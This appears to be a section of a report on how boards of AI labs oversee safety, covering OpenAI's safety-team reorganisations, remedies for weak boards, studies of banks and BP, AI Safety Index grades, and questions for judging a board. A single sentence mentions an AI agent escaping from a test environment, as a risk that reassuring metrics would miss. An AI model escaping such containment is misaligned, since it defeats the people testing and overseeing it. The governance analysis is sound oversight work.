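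### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

Directors can also know less about a subject after the team that studied it no longer exists, even though their rights stay the same. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly since 2024.

In 2023, OpenAI promised that over the following four years its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received this amount. It got far less, through the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

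One of Fortune's sources said nobody had clearly defined the 20%. If it meant 20% of the total spread evenly over four years, a manager could have kept the promise by providing 5% a year, while the team believed it was getting a quarter of what it was due. The accounts of refused requests suggest a bigger problem than how the 20% was counted. OODA Loop quoted Leike as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about "core priorities for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking point".

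Until November 2023, Sutskever was both a director and the team's co-leader, so one board member could see how much computing power the team had. After he lost his seat, the directors had to rely on management for that figure. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not immediately respond to Quartz's questions about the computing power. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work into its wider research.

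Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and was particularly worried about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control most of the AI capability. Few product teams would volunteer a report on whether their own employer was becoming too powerful, so when OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024, the directors lost the people most likely to write one.

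The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. In court, OpenAI's lawyer responded indirectly, asking whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, which OpenAI gets through commercial deals. She agreed that commercial products needed that computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. According to the newspaper, Campbell heard at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close, but other outlets had reported its end about seven months earlier.

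In spring 2026 Altman handed direct oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and of security to Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which credits The Information. Neither Chen nor Brockman is a director. Altman, the only manager on the board, now gets his information on both subjects from other people before he reports to his fellow directors.

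Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left that July. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. The merger could give safety staff an earlier say in how researchers build a model. It also lets one executive settle a disagreement between the two groups before the directors learn of it.

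The last change is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the newspaper's report that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. The company reportedly called this streamlining before a public share sale.

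An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both the company and the newspaper describe work divided by subject, so they mainly disagree about whether a team still exists.

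Who assesses risks that span several subjects matters more to directors than the team's name. A model might be slightly below the danger level in both biology and hacking, and worrying only because it can combine the two. In the process Caputo described in 2024, the Preparedness team could fast-track a dangerous finding to the head of the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send it to management and the board. The SSC should ask Jain who now assesses and escalates these combined risks. If she does it herself, the board has a clear person to question, which may be an improvement.

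The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman was steering the company towards cybersecurity and a confrontation over AI safety. It also said he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August that her time at the company was ending, after eight months in the job. Brockman, who apparently also runs security, lost his board seat in 2023 and has not regained it, so directors who want to hear his side of a safety dispute, or his opponents', have to invite them.

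### Less worrying explanations

A board may seem less active because managers now handle more safety problems themselves. If safety researchers take part in a project from the start, they can fix problems that a separate team would once have reported to the directors. OpenAI's reorganisations fit this explanation, and its decision to pause training after the Hugging Face attack supports it somewhat. The test is whether managers delay models when nothing has yet gone wrong. Directors would know this from the release schedule, but very little of that schedule is public.

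Directors may also have less influence because they know less about AI than managers do. Campbell's worry about the post-2023 directors' safety experience gives this explanation some support. Deferring to managers on a technical question can be sensible, since a director who overrules experts without understanding the subject could make a model less safe. The explanation is weaker now that Kolter and Christiano have joined, though it may still apply to the rest of the board.

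Finally, a new board may be working without saying so publicly, as the SSC was when it made two requests for delays, which Kolter later disclosed. A board's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has been sidelined. The reorganisations are stronger evidence that the directors' sources of information have changed, but they don't show that the directors know less, because the SSC could have demanded new reports to replace the old ones.

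### Remedies

| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Appointments that favour the chief executive; fatigue | Long terms tire directors, while short ones let a chief executive outlast them |
| Protected succession | Unfilled seats; appointments | Independent directors may still choose someone agreeable |
| Directors' own staff | Withheld information; fatigue | Staff still need access to the company's systems |
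| Written mandates | Control of the agenda; observers' weak position; roles that lapse when a director leaves | A majority of the board can usually rewrite them |
| Scheduled sessions without management | Control of the agenda; doubts that directors keep to themselves | Directors know only what they brought into the room |

Term length involves a trade-off. If the SSC's five members served staggered five-year terms, the whole committee could change during a chief executive's five years in the job. With ten-year terms, only half of it would. Caputo points to the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. Directors may find it hard to keep asking a lab difficult questions for 14 years, so a single term of seven or eight might be a better compromise. Protection from removal without cause matters as much as length, because a fixed term gives directors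 little security if the board can end it early.

Protected succession means that a vacancy must be filled by a deadline and the chief executive has no vote on who fills it. The independent directors could keep a short list of willing candidates and review it every year. For seats reserved for people outside the company's board, they could agree to let the SSC nominate the successor.

Giving directors their own staff would do the most to prevent information from being withheld, for the reason given in the last row of the earlier example. If two or three analysts could read test results directly, managers would gain less by withholding information. The committee should hire these analysts and set their pay. It also needs a budget fixed for several years, so that management can't cut it after an awkward finding.

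A written mandate should say which subjects the board must discuss and how often, and who takes over each duty when a director leaves. Without one, Holden Karnofsky's weekly visits apparently ended when he left the board. The mandate could also require the board to record an observer's objection and answer it before voting. Before management closes or merges a safety team, it should have to tell the committee who will write that team's reports.

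Sessions without management work best when they are routine. Coles and colleagues note that the stock exchange rules of 2002 required listed companies' boards to hold them. A chief executive will take a specially called private meeting as a sign that something is wrong, but not one that happens every quarter. Regular sessions also give directors a chance to compare notes, as some of OpenAI's directors did in 2023 about Toner's seat.

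None of these remedies does much about dependence on investors and staff. Caputo cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who doubts that any internal safeguard will last unless the lab's basic structure includes a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general come closer to providing such a power than a board resolution does, because managers, investors and employees can't cancel them by threatening to leave.

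## Judging whether a board's oversight works

An effective board and an idle one can look the same from outside. Managers who expect directors to reject a risky launch may never propose it, so outsiders see no rejection. Nor can they see the accidents a board prevents. The minutes might show what the directors did, but companies keep them private. Outsiders learned how little Blue Bell's directors had discussed food safety only after three people had died and shareholders had sued.

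A clean safety record helps less than one might expect. In this invented example, an outsider thinks a lab's board is equally likely to be effective or idle. In any year, a serious accident has a 2% chance of happening under an effective board and a 6% chance under an idle one. The chance of five years without an accident is then:

- Effective board: 0.98⁵ = 0.904
- Idle board: 0.94⁵ = 0.734

After five quiet years, the outsider should raise their estimate that the board is effective only from 50% to 55% (0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.734)), even though an idle board triples the risk.

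A record of the board's decisions would be far more useful, but labs rarely publish one. Suppose an effective board has an 80% chance of changing at least one important decision in five years, and an idle board has a 10% chance. An outsider who initially sees a 50% chance that the board is effective would raise that estimate to 89% after learning of such a change, or lower it to 18% after learning that there had been none.

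In other industries, researchers have compared many boards at once, and investigators have examined single companies after a disaster.

### Banks with stronger risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Working mostly from public filings, they built a yearly index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It combined six facts:

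- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, who watches over risk across the whole company
- whether that officer was an executive officer
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks

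The measure of risk was each bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, this loss was 13.2% smaller the next year, which would reduce the typical loss to about 4.1%. In a comparison across different banks, the loss was only 5.4% smaller. Banks with a high index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

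A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer, even if the officer doesn't affect how much risk it takes. Comparing each bank with itself over time doesn't fully rule this out, because a bank may become more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they accept that the effect of a bank's caution is very hard to separate from the effect of its risk officer.

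Two of their other findings are discouraging for anyone judging a lab. Outside the crisis years, a bank's index was not associated with its stock returns, so investors apparently did not reward strong controls until something went wrong. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards. A lab's board may not learn much from an incident like the Hugging Face attack either, unless someone makes sure it does.

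The study is more direct evidence for a powerful risk officer than for a powerful board, because four of the six facts in its index are about the officer. Its measure of danger doesn't transfer to AI labs. A bank's share price falls when its loans go bad, but much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who own no shares in the lab. The index would be easier to copy, because a lab could disclose the rank and relative pay of its head of safety, and how often its safety committee meets, without revealing anything about its models.

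### Outside directors and the cost of information

Adding independent directors is a common remedy for weak oversight, but it can backfire. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010), like the study by Coles and colleagues, looks at companies that new American rules forced to add outside directors. Forced additions are less likely than voluntary ones to be a response to how a company is already doing.

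Duchin and colleagues then separated companies by how hard it was for an outsider to understand them. They measured this by how many financial analysts followed a company, and how much the analysts' forecasts differed from each other and from the actual results. When outsiders joined the board, performance improved at companies that were easy to understand and got worse at those that were hard to understand. In an earlier version of the study, they added that companies choose their boards as if they already know this.

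An AI lab is hard to understand. Financial analysts mostly forecast a company's revenue and profits, which doesn't help a director much in judging whether a safeguard works. The study measured business performance, so it can't show that badly informed directors make a lab less safe. They plausibly would, because a director who misreads a test may delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. A board can make its own lab easier to understand by getting access to raw test results or the power to send an auditor to collect them.

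Directors also need time to understand a lab. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) covered a large sample of American industrial companies and counted a board as busy if most of its outside directors sat on three or more boards. Companies with busy boards had lower profits, and their chief executives' departures were less closely linked to poor results. That link was no stronger at companies whose boards had independent but busy directors than at those whose boards were dominated by insiders.

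Heavy committee work within one company, by contrast, seems to improve oversight. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) found better monitoring where most independent directors served on at least two of the board's three main committees. Those companies overpaid their chief executives less and manipulated their earnings less, but their boards gave worse strategic advice. Because a lab's safety committee exists to monitor, better monitoring would often justify weaker advice. Neither study measured safety, and directors who take on more committee work may simply be more conscientious.

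### BP's board after Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP formed and paid for one, chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In January 2007 the panel reported "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries. The other four had not had a disaster on that scale, so a director who judged their safety by major accidents would have missed the problem.

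According to CBS News, the panel found that BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. Injury rates mostly reflect more common accidents, such as falls, and can improve while a plant becomes more likely to explode. A lab's board could make the same mistake if managers showed it a falling rate of harmful chatbot answers. Even if the figure were accurate, directors could not use it to judge whether an AI agent could escape from a test environment.

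The panel wanted BP's board to monitor refinery safety itself. It recommended that the board hire an independent monitor to report every year for at least five years, and that the board publish its progress annually, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. The Chemical Safety Board also called for a new director with expertise in process safety.

In April 2010, within those five years, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 people. The Baker panel had examined refineries, so its advice on monitoring did not cover drilling. OpenAI's committee may have a similar gap in its oversight of unreleased models.

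The BP panel examined only one company, after a disaster, when everyone knew where to look. Without a comparison group, it couldn't establish that a better-informed board would have prevented the explosion. Refinery engineers also know fairly well which pressures and temperatures are dangerous, whereas labs have few such limits to give their directors. The warning about convenient figures does apply to labs, because it concerns how managers report, whatever the company makes.

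### How the AI Safety Index grades the labs

The best-known public ratings of AI labs come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies from A to F in six categories. One category is governance and accountability, which has four indicators:

- the company's legal structure and mandate
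- how much of its whistleblowing policy it makes public
- the quality of that policy, which the institute scored from 0 to 10 on 29 points
- its record of treating employees who raise concerns

Experts chose their own weights for the indicators. A grade of B means that the company has defined governance roles with minor gaps, and a C means that it has only basic mechanisms, which it applies unclearly or inconsistently.

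| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Main basis for the policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | Published policy |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 5.6 | Answers to the institute's survey |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and survey answers |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | Answers to an earlier survey |
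| Mistral | F | 0.5 | Short public statement |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | Nothing found |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | Nothing found |

The scores measure disclosure at least as much as quality, because a company got zero on any point the institute had no information about. Google DeepMind has not published its policy but described it in the survey, and scored almost the same as Anthropic. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that only five of the nine companies took part this time. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

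Some of the zeros are still informative. No company showed that it measures whether its reporting system works, for example by tracking retaliation or employees' satisfaction with the outcome. The experts also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

The category's bigger weakness for judging a board is that three of its four indicators are about whistleblowing, and none measures whether the directors have ever changed a decision. The experts' evidence on Google DeepMind's legal structure was a single line describing it as a for-profit company that is part of Google.

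The institute dealt with boards more directly in a separate category on safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. It noted that OpenAI's committee "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". That wording is broad enough to cover stopping a release, though it doesn't mention releases. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework still named no board committee for risk, and Meta's framework from the same month did not specify what power Meta's board has over releases.

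The evidence for the index ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, its dismissal of three safety researchers or Anthropic's share filing. The institute also has positions of its own, and in another category it gives companies credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence.

### Five questions for a board

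An outsider can put these questions to a lab, and a new director can put them to colleagues.

1. **Can the body name a decision it changed?** The change counts only if management had planned something else. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for a model called o1, but a review can leave every decision as it was.
2. **Does it receive documents that management did not select?** Examples are raw test records, an auditor's findings or a complaint that goes straight to a director. BP's injury rates show what can happen when a company relies on one reassuring figure.
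3. **Can those it oversees replace it?** Here "no" is the good answer. The research on co-opted boards suggests that directors are easier on a chief executive who was there when they joined, and the power to remove them would add to that pressure.
4. **Does it meet staff alone?** The evidence for this question is weaker. It comes from individual cases, such as the employee who told an OpenAI director about the Indian test of GPT-4, and not from a comparison of companies.
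5. **Has it the expertise and the hours?** At least one member who is independent of management should be able to tell a good safety test from a bad one. Outsiders can seldom learn how many hours directors work, but they can count the other boards and jobs that each director has.

A "no" to the first question means little for a committee in its first year, but after thirty launches the same answer would be hard to explain, even if managers had become good at guessing what the directors would accept.

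The table applies the questions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's board, using only public documents. "Not disclosed" means the document named there or, if none is named, the last one named above contains no answer. For Anthropic, that document is mostly the institute's summary of the company's policies, so an answer may exist in a document the institute did not summarise.

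| Question | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's board |
|---|---|---|
| Can it name a decision it changed? | Yes: Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman | Not disclosed: Future of Life Institute |
| Does it receive documents that management did not select? | Yes, from one assessment: Transluce's announcement of its pilot | Yes, for one kind of complaint: Future of Life Institute |
| Can those it oversees replace it? | Yes: OpenAI's published lists of directors | No, for most seats: Fortune's report on the share filing |
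| Does it meet staff alone? | Not disclosed: OpenAI's September 2024 update | Not disclosed: Future of Life Institute |
| Has it the expertise? | Yes: the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of Christiano | Not disclosed |
| Has it the hours? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Several of these answers are weaker than they look. The public knows about the SSC's two requests for delays only because Musk sued OpenAI. Without the lawsuit, the first row would read "not disclosed" for both labs. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI start in early December 2026, so the SSC may not see the findings until January 2027. OpenAI also decides what Transluce may examine.

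Six of the Foundation's eleven directors are not on the SSC, and all six are also directors of the company. If a simple majority can change a committee's membership, those six could replace the SSC's members without the agreement of anyone on it, though Altman could not do so alone.

OpenAI has promised the committee contact with the safety and security teams, but has not promised that this will happen without managers present. The committee does well on expertise, since Kolter and Christiano both do technical research on AI. On the day of his appointment, Christiano wrote that the other members' seriousness about the risks was encouraging. His opinion is informed, but there was not yet much of the committee's work to judge.

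Anthropic's board is better protected against having its directors replaced, because the founders cannot vote on the seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills. The protection is incomplete because the trustees consult Anthropic when they choose their successors.

The only documents that Anthropic's directors receive unfiltered are complaints about the officer in charge of its safety policy. They also receive each risk report, but only after the chief executive and that officer approve it. The April 2026 version of the policy requires explicit approval from both the board and the Trust only when a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already create. In other cases, the institute could not tell whether either body has a veto. No public document shows that the board has ever refused approval.

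Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a director and a former AI researcher, but he can't provide independent expertise on his own decisions. The board would need another member with a technical background in safety to clearly have independent expertise.

Anthropic has more gaps in this table than OpenAI but a better governance grade from the institute. The two results are compatible because the institute mostly graded policies for employees who raise concerns. The table also doesn't show that OpenAI's oversight is better, since it compares a committee with a whole board, and only the board can dismiss a chief executive.

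A new director could fill most of the gaps within a month by asking for the committee's last six agendas, the raw records behind one recent test result, and an hour with the engineer who ran the test. For each decision the committee says it changed, the director should ask to see management's original proposal. Otherwise, a committee that wants to look active could request an inconsequential two-day delay and count it as a success.

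Labs could also answer several of these questions in public without revealing secrets about their models. Each year they could publish how often the safety committee met, how many hours its members worked, how many times it spoke to staff without managers present, and how many decisions it changed.
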